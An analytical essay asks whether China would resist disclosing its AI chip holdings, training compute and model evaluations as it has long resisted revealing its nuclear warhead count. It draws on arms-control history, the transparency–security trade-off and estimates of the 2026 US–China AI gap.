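# Would China Resist Disclosing Its AI Compute and Capabilities as It Resisted Warhead Transparency?

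## What is being compared: warhead counts and AI disclosure

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and has never published the size of its arsenal. American governments have asked it to do so for decades, and Chinese officials have answered that such openness exposes the weaker side. The United States and China began government talks on artificial intelligence in 2024 and agreed in 2026 to resume them. Many of the agreements these talks might produce would require similar openness, with each government telling the other how many advanced chips its firms hold, how much computation went into its AI models, and what those models can do. China trails the United States in AI, as it has long trailed in nuclear weapons, and informed people disagree about whether it would therefore give the same answer.

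Warhead transparency means telling other states how many nuclear warheads one has, of what types and where, with or without checks. A declaration is a state's own formal statement of what it holds or does, before anyone checks it. The United States made one in May 2010, when it announced that its stockpile had stood at 5,113 warheads the previous September, but other governments had no way to check the number. Verification is how another party confirms that a declaration is true. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, used both. Each government sent the other figures for its deployed missiles, bombers and warheads twice a year, and each could then send inspectors to a base, where they picked a missile and counted the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads beforehand, so the inspectors learned how many there were but little about how they were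 built. The covers addressed what arms controllers call the transparency–security trade-off, in which access good enough to show compliance can also reveal what a rival could exploit.

A state can accept declarations and refuse inspectors. China has declined to declare even a number.

### Three kinds of AI disclosure

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Analysts count it in chips or in total operations (usually abbreviated FLOP). Since one chip may do many times the work of another, they often convert everything into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100. This compares theoretical speed and ignores differences in memory and software.

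Chip holdings are the number, type, origin and location of the advanced AI chips that a country's firms and agencies control or rent. For example, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that the site contains Huawei's own Ascend chips, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, and can supply them with 170 megawatts. It based the estimate on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and its knowledge of chip supply. A Chinese declaration of chip holdings would replace the estimate with a count for this and every other site, and would state where the chips came from.

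A training run is the computation that produces a model, described by its size, duration, hardware and data. Epoch AI estimates that the run behind DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It estimates that the run behind Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶, nearly 150 times as much. The institute labels the Chinese figure "confident" and the American one "speculative". Among models released up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI has a size for most of the leading Chinese runs but for few of the recent American ones. On this one item, Chinese companies appear to have been more open than American ones.

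Evaluation results are findings from tests of what a model can do, including dangerous abilities such as cyberattack or help with biological weapons. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one test, which drew on 285 difficult hacking challenges, it solved 32 percent, a figure inferred from part of the set, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on Nvidia chips in the cloud and did not need permission, because DeepSeek publishes its models' trained parameters, known as open weights, so anyone can run and test them.

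The same exercise is a small example of an outside check on a company's claim that needed no treaty. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models then two months old, but on CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, it matched a model eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the gap, which came mostly from which tests each side ran. CAISI belongs to the rival government and has no reason to flatter a Chinese company, but it committed to its list of tests in advance, which makes its result somewhat more credible.

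### The American lead in 2026

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones run from a couple of months to most of a year. On 1 May 2026, CAISI published an estimate of about eight months. Chris McGuire also gave eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the two countries' leaders met that May. McGuire handled US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, but its data stop at December 2025.

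Later tests of particular skills have found a smaller gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, on cyber tasks. The model performed about as well as an American model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer ones, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI was comparing open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but the two comparisons are nearly the same here. In July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though it found that the model's overall abilities still lagged the American frontier.

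Stanford University's AI Index gives the smallest gap, with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, as Caixin Global reported in *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The figure dates from March 2026 and is based on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A model can win such votes and still do badly at breaking into a network or at a long programming job, so the figure does not contradict CAISI's. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Chinese analysts cited it in reply to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

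Estimates of the lag vary partly because analysts measure it differently. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom has an exact American match in ability. Analysts must compare it with the nearest American model above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both series. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that using the nearest model above or below overstates or understates the lag. For mid-2026, a fair summary is that Chinese models trail by four to eight months on demanding tests.

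The compute gap is of another order. McGuire estimated in May 2026 that China would produce only about 2 percent of the AI computing power of US firms that year. Other estimates are higher, largely because they measure something else:

| What the estimate covers | China's figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute that China produces in 2026, against US firms | about 2% | McGuire, May 2026 |
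| Huawei's output in 2026, against Nvidia's | under 4% | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Share of the world's AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, smuggled chips left out | just over 5% | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, against the world's largest AI data centre | 7% | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Share of the world's AI compute that has ended up in China since 2022 (United States: 72%) | about 10% | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

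The 2 percent figure measures production. China owns more than it makes, because its firms bought American chips while they legally could and have since obtained them by other routes. The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the figures for Horinger and for compute since 2022 come from its *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, those totals come to 880,000 and 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the upper end of Epoch AI's margin of error, Huawei reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's total. Huawei's software is also less mature, so the gap in practice is probably wider.

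All these figures are outsiders' estimates, and those for holdings are the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute, and the upper estimate would be more than half. Chinese firms also rent American chips in other countries. Rimjhim Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that this could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Federal Reserve staff (2026) called their own Chinese figures lower bounds, partly because of the "broader opacity" of data on China's computing infrastructure. Washington would therefore learn a good deal from a declaration of chip holdings.

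### Export controls

Much of the compute gap results from US export controls, which restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and related cloud access. In October 2022, as McGuire recounts in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Washington banned the export to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100. It also stops Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan, and since December 2024 it has controlled the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. The United States and its allies also withhold the best chipmaking machines, which McGuire says has left China's leading manufacturer stuck at a generation of technology that Nvidia last used in 2020. In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the chip ban, announcing that it would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than any it had approved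 for China before. The rule that followed in January 2026 gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. By late May, according to the Fudan University analysts, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered no chips; Beijing disliked the terms and worried about tampering. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to limit Chinese access to rented chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts at about 750 H100s. The department also extended licensing to advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

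### Three predictions

Some observers, including McGuire, expect Beijing to resist again because it is still the weaker party and disclosure would again show its weaknesses to a stronger rival. Others expect AI to be different because Chinese companies already publish models and technical details of a kind that no nuclear weapons programme would release, and because both governments fear what criminals or terrorists might do with AI. A third view is that Beijing's response will depend on the terms, and that it will weigh what it would lose by disclosing against what Washington offers in return, especially access to chips.

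There are reasons to think Beijing would not answer all three requests alike. Chip holdings are the closest AI equivalent to a warhead count, because chips are physical objects at known addresses and China has far fewer of them than the United States. A truthful list would also show which chips were smuggled in and which are in rented data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department could use it to decide what to restrict next.

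Companies hold the information about their training runs, and several already publish enough for outsiders to estimate a run's size. Hardware is more awkward to disclose. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. If he is right, a full description of those runs would implicate someone in the supply chain.

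Evaluation results are the least like warheads. CAISI and AISI can test open-weight Chinese models at any time, and Chinese models trail American ones by only months in capability, so China has less weakness to hide. Beijing could withhold only what it knows about models that outsiders cannot download, including any the Chinese military has built, and Washington would be most curious about those.

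## How China answered demands for warhead transparency

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, the Chinese government promised never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances". It did not disclose how many bombs it had or meant to build. Chinese diplomats have since answered requests for a warhead count by pointing to that promise. All published figures for China's arsenal are foreign estimates. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cited in AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions*, estimated that China had 620 warheads in January 2026, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. The American and Russian totals include retired weapons awaiting dismantlement.

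### What China showed and what it kept back

Wu Riqiang spent six years as a missile designer at a state-owned company before becoming an academic at Renmin University in Beijing. In a chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), he reviewed what the government had deliberately or inadvertently disclosed about its nuclear forces. He found that it cared most about conveying its intentions, then about recounting the programme's history, then about describing its existing forces. It barely mentioned its future plans.

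China showed its weapons mainly at parades. Its missile troops first appeared in public on National Day in 1984. Television commentators gave only the type of each weapon at that parade and the next, in 1999, but began naming the missiles in 2009. At the parade of September 2025, the army displayed five kinds of nuclear weapon, for launch from land, sea and air, according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune. Between 2005 and 2011, Chinese officers also received US defence secretaries Donald Rumsfeld and Robert Gates, and Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at the missile force's headquarters. The government published three documents on arms control between 1995 and 2005 and seven on national defence between 1998 and 2010.

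Much more information became public indirectly. Official histories and memoirs published since the 1980s refer to missiles by code names that readers can easily match to the actual missiles. Chinese engineers wrote journal articles on the trajectory and guidance of an anti-ship ballistic missile, the DF-21D, years before it appeared in a parade, and the Pentagon reproduced a figure from one of these papers in its 2009 report on China's military. In 2014 military enthusiasts found a work report on the website of a provincial environmental monitoring centre that mentioned the DF-41, a long-range missile China had not yet officially acknowledged. The page soon became inaccessible.

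The government did not disclose how many warheads it had, where it stored and deployed them, or how it decided how many were enough. Wu thought outsiders had a fair idea of the number anyway. He called the Federation of American Scientists' estimate the most credible in the public domain, and Zhang Hui of Harvard University had calculated how much weapons-grade material China had made, which limited the arsenal to a few hundred warheads. But the official silence also left room for wild guesses. A team at Georgetown University put the number at 3,000, and a Russian analyst, Victor Yesin, put it at 1,600 to 1,800.

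Wu's test for what China could safely reveal was whether the information would help someone attack it. The exact number and locations of its warheads would help an enemy plan a strike that destroyed them all. The name of a new missile, or news of its test flight, would discourage an attack by showing that China could hit back. What China has disclosed and kept secret fits this test well, with one large exception. Wu considered the rough size of the arsenal, which he gave as no more than 300 warheads, safe to reveal. He urged Beijing to publish a white paper with a ceiling of 300 or 500, but it has never done so.

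### Where China accepted notice or inspection

China has sometimes been far more open. In the 1980s and 1990s, Chinese and American nuclear weapons laboratories had close exchanges, and American visitors saw almost all of China's weapons development sites, as well as its test sites. According to Wu, China knew some visitors were intelligence officers but let them in because the two governments trusted each other fairly well. The exchanges stopped after 1999, when a US congressional committee accused China in the Cox Report of stealing American warhead designs. Beijing called the charge groundless, and later American attempts to revive the visits failed.

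China has also accepted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the negotiations, the United States pressed for on-site inspections and China wanted more limits on them. Later, the US Senate attached restrictions to inspections when it ratified the convention, while Chinese officials and companies, by Wu's account, welcomed the inspectors. Wu offers this as proof that China can live with transparency, but inspectors at a chemical plant learn nothing about nuclear missiles, and every member of the convention accepts the same rules. China also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has not ratified the treaty, but it hosts several of the monitoring stations, which can detect nuclear explosions but not how many warheads a country has.

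Notice of missile launches is a more telling case because it concerns the nuclear forces themselves. China and Russia have a formal agreement to warn each other of launches. Beijing has rebuffed calls for any new agreement of this kind, yet it voluntarily warned the United States and other countries before it fired missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Such launches are rare; the one in July 2026 was the third since the 1980s, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). China evidently sees some use in giving warnings but objects to being obliged to give them. Similarly, it has reported its military spending to the United Nations every year since 2007 under a voluntary scheme, according to Asia News Network's *China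 releases white paper on arms control in new era*.

### The reasons Chinese officials gave

China set out its official position on openness about weapons in a 1991 working paper for the UN Disarmament Commission and has changed it little since. It argued that because openness is a means to peace, no state should have to give up any security for it, and participation should be voluntary. In 1993, Peng Qingyuan, a senior member of China's legislature, added that the countries with the largest and most sophisticated arsenals had a duty to disclose theirs first.

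In March 2012 the state-run magazine Beijing Review printed a blunter version by a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. He made the weaker-side argument that strong and weak states should not be held to the same standard of transparency. A strong state frightens its enemies by showing its forces, he wrote, whereas weaker ones "will become even more vulnerable if their limited military resources are exposed". Shen Dingli, an arms control expert at Fudan University, had drawn the same conclusion about American motives three years earlier. Wang (2009) reported in *U.S. Makes an Irrational Request* that Shen said Washington knew well how much weaker China was and wanted its secrets in order to measure that weakness exactly and intimidate China more.

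Wu explains the military reasoning behind the argument by comparing nuclear powers. The United States and Russia could exchange warhead numbers and even the coordinates of their bases because each had so many weapons that no surprise attack could destroy them all. Britain and France have small arsenals, but they keep at least one very quiet submarine on patrol, so they can publish how many missiles they own without helping anyone find them. When Wu was writing, China had a small force, did not usually keep its land-based missiles on alert, and could not build quiet submarines. Neither China nor its enemies could be sure that any of its weapons would survive an attack. An American planner who knew how many warheads China had and where they were could calculate whether a strike would destroy them all. Without that information, the planner had to worry that a strike would miss a few, and China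 relied on that worry to deter an attack.

Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* in 2020 that China had to maintain "a certain degree of ambiguity in terms of its numbers" to keep its strategy effective, especially while the United States had some 6,000 warheads and hostile policies towards China. Lo, who reported the interview in *American hostility means China can't come clean on its nuclear arsenal*, also recorded Fu's condition for joining arms control talks, which was that the United States commit to reducing its arsenal to about the size of China's.

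Chinese officials also say that they are open about what matters most, their intentions. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, while other nuclear powers are much vaguer about when they would use theirs. Western scholars answer that a government can change its intentions overnight but needs years to change its forces. The 2012 *Beijing Review* article said that China was concentrating on economic development and would not spend heavily on enlarging its arsenal, but China's stockpile has since more than doubled. Even if that assurance was sincere, the later buildup shows why a foreign government would rather know the number of warheads.

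### The 2025 white paper and the Shenzhen summit

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, its first white paper on the subject in twenty years. By then the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads and predicted that it would have 1,000 by 2030. The government explained the expansion in one brief line, saying it was meant to safeguard China's own security and "overall global strategic stability", as quoted in The Tribune. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, found that the white paper gave no size for the force, no limit on it and no means of checking it. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, worked from the Chinese text and found China's earlier positions unchanged. Transparency had to be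 voluntary and suited to each country's conditions, openness about intentions and policies mattered most, and the states with the largest arsenals, the United States and Russia, had to cut first, verifiably and irreversibly.

Rust did not think the secrecy was necessarily a bad sign. He argued that if China gave it up, it might also be giving up a defensive posture, because a state that plans only to retaliate needs its weapons to survive an attack. He also saw a hint that China might accept more voluntary measures to reduce nuclear risks as it grew surer that its arsenal could survive.

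In November 2025 President Trump spoke of a possible denuclearisation plan for the United States, Russia and China, according to UNN's *Trump announced a possible nuclear disarmament plan*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Washington wanted China to join any replacement. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the demand that China join three-way disarmament talks unreasonable and unrealistic, as La Nouvelle Tribune reported in *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). Fu Cong had used the same two adjectives in 2020. Beijing instead proposed that the nuclear powers promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first.

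On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping met Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first time the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had all met together. Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, a formula Jiang Zemin had used as president in 1999. The three leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) points out that they set no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations on cutting arsenals. Xi also proposed a mechanism for communicating in a crisis, but the declaration left it out.

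The pledge was still a small change. Chinese officials had held arms control consultations with the Americans in 2023, then suspended them in 2024 in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. They had also discussed nuclear risks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. But until Shenzhen they had not agreed to discuss those risks in a forum of just the three powers, according to an analysis on the website Responsible Statecraft, which Lebanon24 summarised in *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟*. Beijing has agreed to a new forum, but its position on what it will reveal has not changed.

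Fear of a first strike, a wish to extract something in return, and institutional habit could each account for this record. Chinese officials may well have all three motives. But each suggests a different outcome as China's arsenal grows, and a different response from Beijing to a request for information about AI.

### Protecting a small force

If China hides how many missiles it has so that some will survive an attack, it should have less need for secrecy as the force grows and becomes harder to destroy. Chinese experts have predicted this themselves. Li Bin, who co-edited the volume containing Wu's chapter, expected the survival of China's weapons to depend eventually on hiding their locations rather than their number. In 2025, as Rust recounts, Wu argued in the journal *International Security* that China might be about to enter a new era in which confidence in its arsenal would let it help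 reduce nuclear risks.

The forecast is half right so far. The launch notices and the Shenzhen pledge are the kind of steps Wu had in mind. But China now has about twice as many warheads as when he proposed publishing a ceiling, and it passed up an obvious chance to publish one in the white paper. It also opposed any new transparency commitments at the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, when the expansion was well under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*.

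There is a reasonable defence of the survival explanation. China has built three large fields of missile silos, which are visible on satellite images, but how many contain missiles is still secret. The United States is also planning a much larger missile defence, the Golden Dome. It could stop Chinese missiles more easily if fewer survived an attack, and an exact count would help the Americans decide how many interceptors to buy. On this view, 600 warheads are still too few, and China may become more open at 1,000 or 1,500. That could be true, but it can't be tested for years, and it does not explain why Beijing would refuse to state even an upper limit. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the three powers could promise to keep within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, thinks China would be unlikely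 to pass that limit even if it loaded every launcher it had. Because such a promise would reveal almost nothing, China's response to the proposal would be a good test of whether survival is its real concern.

If this explanation is right, China should resist disclosure about AI less than its warhead record suggests. A model is less vulnerable to attack than a warhead in a silo because its owners can copy it. A rival who learns how much computation went into a training run, or how a model scored on a test, still does not know how to destroy the model. Beijing would still want to hide the locations of data centres that serve its armed forces.

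Chip holdings are harder to classify, because the United States can damage China's AI industry without military force. If Chinese officials see export controls as a form of attack, a list of chips and suppliers would help the US Commerce Department choose targets, as a list of missile bases would help the Air Force. They would then keep the list secret for the same reason, and would presumably become less secretive once Chinese factories could replace whatever Washington cut off.

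### Bargaining from weakness

A government may also withhold information so that it can trade it for something later. China has far fewer weapons to give up than the United States or Russia, so openness is one of the few nuclear concessions it can offer. On this explanation, Beijing would disclose when it got enough in return and stop when relations soured, whatever the state of its missiles.

The timing of several events fits a political explanation. The laboratory exchanges ended after the Cox Report and the arms control consultations after the Taiwan arms sales, though neither event made China's missiles easier to find. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese officials have said increasingly clearly that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear questions. Shen Weizhong, a former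 Chinese diplomat, said in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the Chinese had learned not to keep their side of a promise all at once and would do it step by step. He was talking about relations with Washington in general, at a time when China had delivered only a fraction of most of the farm purchases it had promised, but the same approach would suit warhead transparency just as well.

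If China is bargaining, its position should soften as its arsenal grows, because the gap that justifies its refusal is closing and it has more to trade. Shenzhen could be read that way. China's formal condition, however, is still far from being met. To cut its arsenal to China's present size, as Fu asked in 2020, the United States would have to give up nearly nine warheads in ten, and even if China had 1,000 warheads it would have to give up eight in ten. No American government has come close to offering this, so nobody knows whether Beijing would then keep its side of the bargain. Setting a condition that the other side will never meet is also a convenient way to refuse, which makes bargaining hard to distinguish from a flat refusal. The Soviet Union also resisted inspectors while its arsenal trailed, and its case offers some evidence on this point.

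The AI prediction is more definite. Beijing would treat declaring its chips as a concession and ask for something in exchange, most obviously more chips. It would start with the disclosures that gave away the least, and it would break off talks when Washington tightened chip controls. It would probably also adapt the old rule that the countries with the largest arsenals go first. American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so Chinese negotiators could ask them to declare theirs before China declared anything. The Shenzhen summit only weakly supports this prediction. Xi signed the nuclear pledge even though a new US rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect the same day, but the pledge committed him to so little that he had no need to withhold it.

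### Institutional habit

Much Chinese secrecy serves no security purpose. When Wu was writing, the address of the missile force's headquarters was still secret, years after American defence secretaries had visited it. China showed a new destroyer to the Russian public in 2007 and to its own public in 2010. Wu traced this secrecy to the decades after 1949, when the country was in real danger and the government classified everything to do with the military, which he thought was rational at the time. The rules later stayed in place through inertia. China had no good procedure for declassifying information, and no department stood to gain from releasing it. A 2008 regulation required government bodies to report on their disclosures every year, but the ministries of defence and state security had never published such a report.

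Secrecy that comes from this kind of habit doesn't depend on the size of the arsenal, so it should continue as the arsenal grows, and it has. The best evidence is Beijing's response after foreign researchers found the silo fields. State media said they were windmills, the government made no comment, and officials later denied that China was expanding its forces significantly. Zhao observes that if American weapons were the main reason for the expansion, Beijing had every incentive to say so and put pressure on Washington. A government hiding its numbers for bargaining could also have used the discovery.

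Wu had expected transparency to improve as Chinese society opened up. Instead, Zhao finds, policymaking has become more closed under Xi, and China's traditional nuclear experts have lost influence. Zhao also observed, Semafor reported in May 2026, that many senior Chinese officials and experts know little about the country's nuclear strategy, which would make it hard for them to argue for publishing warhead numbers.

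Habit alone cannot explain China's secrecy, because leaders have made exceptions when they wanted to. They let Americans into the weapons laboratories and showed missiles on television. Fu also gave a considered argument for ambiguity. The most plausible explanation is that the military keeps everything secret by default, leaders make exceptions for political reasons, and they have never disclosed the exact number of warheads because they fear a first strike.

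How this applies to AI depends on who holds the information. The army and the security services would keep quiet about their own models and chips. Private companies developed outside that system and have customers and investors to impress, so they would keep publishing what they find useful to publish. Chinese openness about AI would then last only as long as the state left disclosure to the companies, and an order classifying the size of training runs would affect it more than any diplomat's speech.

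The government's statements on AI offer little reassurance that China would disclose what it has. Mokry contrasts Beijing's willingness to discuss rules for AI, cyberspace and outer space with its reluctance to discuss nuclear numbers. The 2025 white paper calls for human control over military AI, but she found almost nothing in it about how anyone would monitor compliance, for AI or the other new fields. In 1964, the government similarly made a promise about how it would use nuclear weapons but gave no figures for how many it had.

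## The view that Beijing will resist again

People who expect Beijing to refuse can draw on a general theory of why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) noted that two rivals could both arm less, keep the same balance of power and save money, yet they almost never agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman thought the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, was insufficient, because a government that wants to prove its honesty can let in enough inspectors to catch any cheating. So they asked why governments keep inspectors out.

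### The condition for an agreement

Their answer is the transparency–security trade-off. Suppose one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitoring has to be good enough that it would probably catch cheating, which sets a minimum level of access. But an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. If the monitoring state learns enough, it will do better by breaking the agreement and using what it knows than by keeping its word. The other state can foresee this and will not allow that much access, which sets a maximum. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

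The condition matters only when the monitoring state needs the other's help. If its own satellites and spies can catch cheating, the two states do not need inspectors, as Washington and Moscow did not in their early agreements on missiles in fixed silos. Satellites can find a Chinese data centre, but they cannot show how many chips China has, least of all how many have been smuggled in.

An agreement that both sides want can still fail if cheating is too hard to detect. In a hypothetical case, an agreement is worth 10 to each of two rivals because it spares them a race. A side that cheats gains 40 if it goes undetected and nothing if it is caught, because the agreement then ends. With an even chance of detection, cheating is worth 20 on average, twice as much as honesty. With a 75 percent chance, it is worth 10, the same as honesty. Each side must therefore give the other enough access to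 have at least a 75 percent chance of detecting cheating.

Access also exposes weaknesses. Assume that what a rival could gain by exploiting them grows in step with the chance of detection, and that it is larger when the side opening up is the weaker one:

| Side that opens up | Rival's possible gain at complete openness | Rival's possible gain at 75% | Most it can safely allow |
|---|---|---|---|
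| Stronger | 12 | 9 | 83% |
| Weaker | 20 | 15 | 50% |

The stronger side can safely allow 75 percent, because its rival would gain 9 by breaking the agreement and lose 10. If the weaker side allowed 75 percent, its rival could gain 15, which is more than the agreement is worth, and would be tempted to break it. The weaker side therefore stops at 50 percent, which is too little for the stronger side to be confident that the weaker side is honest, and the agreement fails.

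Either of two modest changes would make the agreement workable. If cheating gained a side 20 instead of 40, a 50 percent chance of detection would be enough. If inspections exposed less, so that the weaker side stood to lose 13 at complete openness, it could safely allow 77 percent openness. A less valuable agreement would be harder to sustain. If it saved each side only 5, it would need an 87.5 percent chance of detection, while the weaker side could safely allow only 25 percent openness. This is a problem for an agreement merely to exchange figures on AI, because it would not spare either side a race. It would give each side fewer surprises, which is probably worth less than avoiding a race, although a side would also gain less by lying about a figure than by building a weapon in secret.

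### Does the weaker side have more to lose?

The example assumes that the weaker side has more to lose. Coe and Vaynman do not claim this as a rule, but some of their cases fit it well. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The minister responsible for the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". He worried less about an enemy than about France, which relied on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany and might stop believing that promise.

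Iraq suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes ran his personal security. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA was helping his opponents. It had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China refused to list its chips, its reasons would be similarly unclear. It might have more chips than anyone thought, or fewer, or it might expect Washington to use the list against it.

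Strong states have also refused inspections. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed letting inspectors visit almost any missile site in either country at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and radar. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, after the Americans suggested narrower inspections. These included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the other missiles worked. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. On this account, Moscow had not been refusing in order to get better terms.

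The INF case also shows the theory's main weakness for predicting what China will do. Coe and Vaynman judged how severe the trade-off was from what officials thought at the time, and officials on both sides changed their minds within a few years. Nobody can measure in advance how much Beijing thinks it would lose. Vaynman has since looked at domestic politics as well. Her 2026 book, as summarised by New Books Network in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

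### What a monitor would learn about AI

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies the theory to training runs in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation. A joint body would compare the companies' records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong.

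Daley writes that, to confirm a run stayed below the threshold, the monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. It could then also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its training. Even a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing base is. American officials would value the breakdown records highly, because China is trying to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's and outsiders can only estimate how well the replacements work. The monitor could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so a government deciding what to reveal has to guess what future systems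 will be able to infer.

Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A government worried about espionage releases less information, so its rival becomes less sure of its compliance and asks for more, which confirms the original worry. He offers this as a warning based on reasoning and cites no case of it happening with AI.

He also gives a reason to expect the leader to refuse disclosure, contrary to the weaker-side argument. If a lead in AI could become permanent, advance notice of large training runs would help the country that is behind. In the example above, the 12 and the 20 would swap, and China could then gain more from American declarations than it lost by its own.

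### Tong Zhao on Chinese strategists

Much of the evidence on whether Chinese officials reason as the theory supposes comes from Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who worked in Beijing before moving to Washington. *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (2022), which Zhao wrote for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviews public sources on Chinese views and practices on verification, so he knows the Chinese literature better than most people who write about it in English.

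In *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control*, Panda asked Zhao in 2020 whether the Chinese government had the expertise for such negotiations. Zhao said it had capable engineers who followed foreign research on verification, but few people who developed specific proposals to suit China. He said so many offices had a say that several could block any proposal. He added that the government's geopolitical strategists, whose views mattered most, knew little about arms control and deeply distrusted it, seeing it as something a stronger party often uses to make a weaker one less secure.

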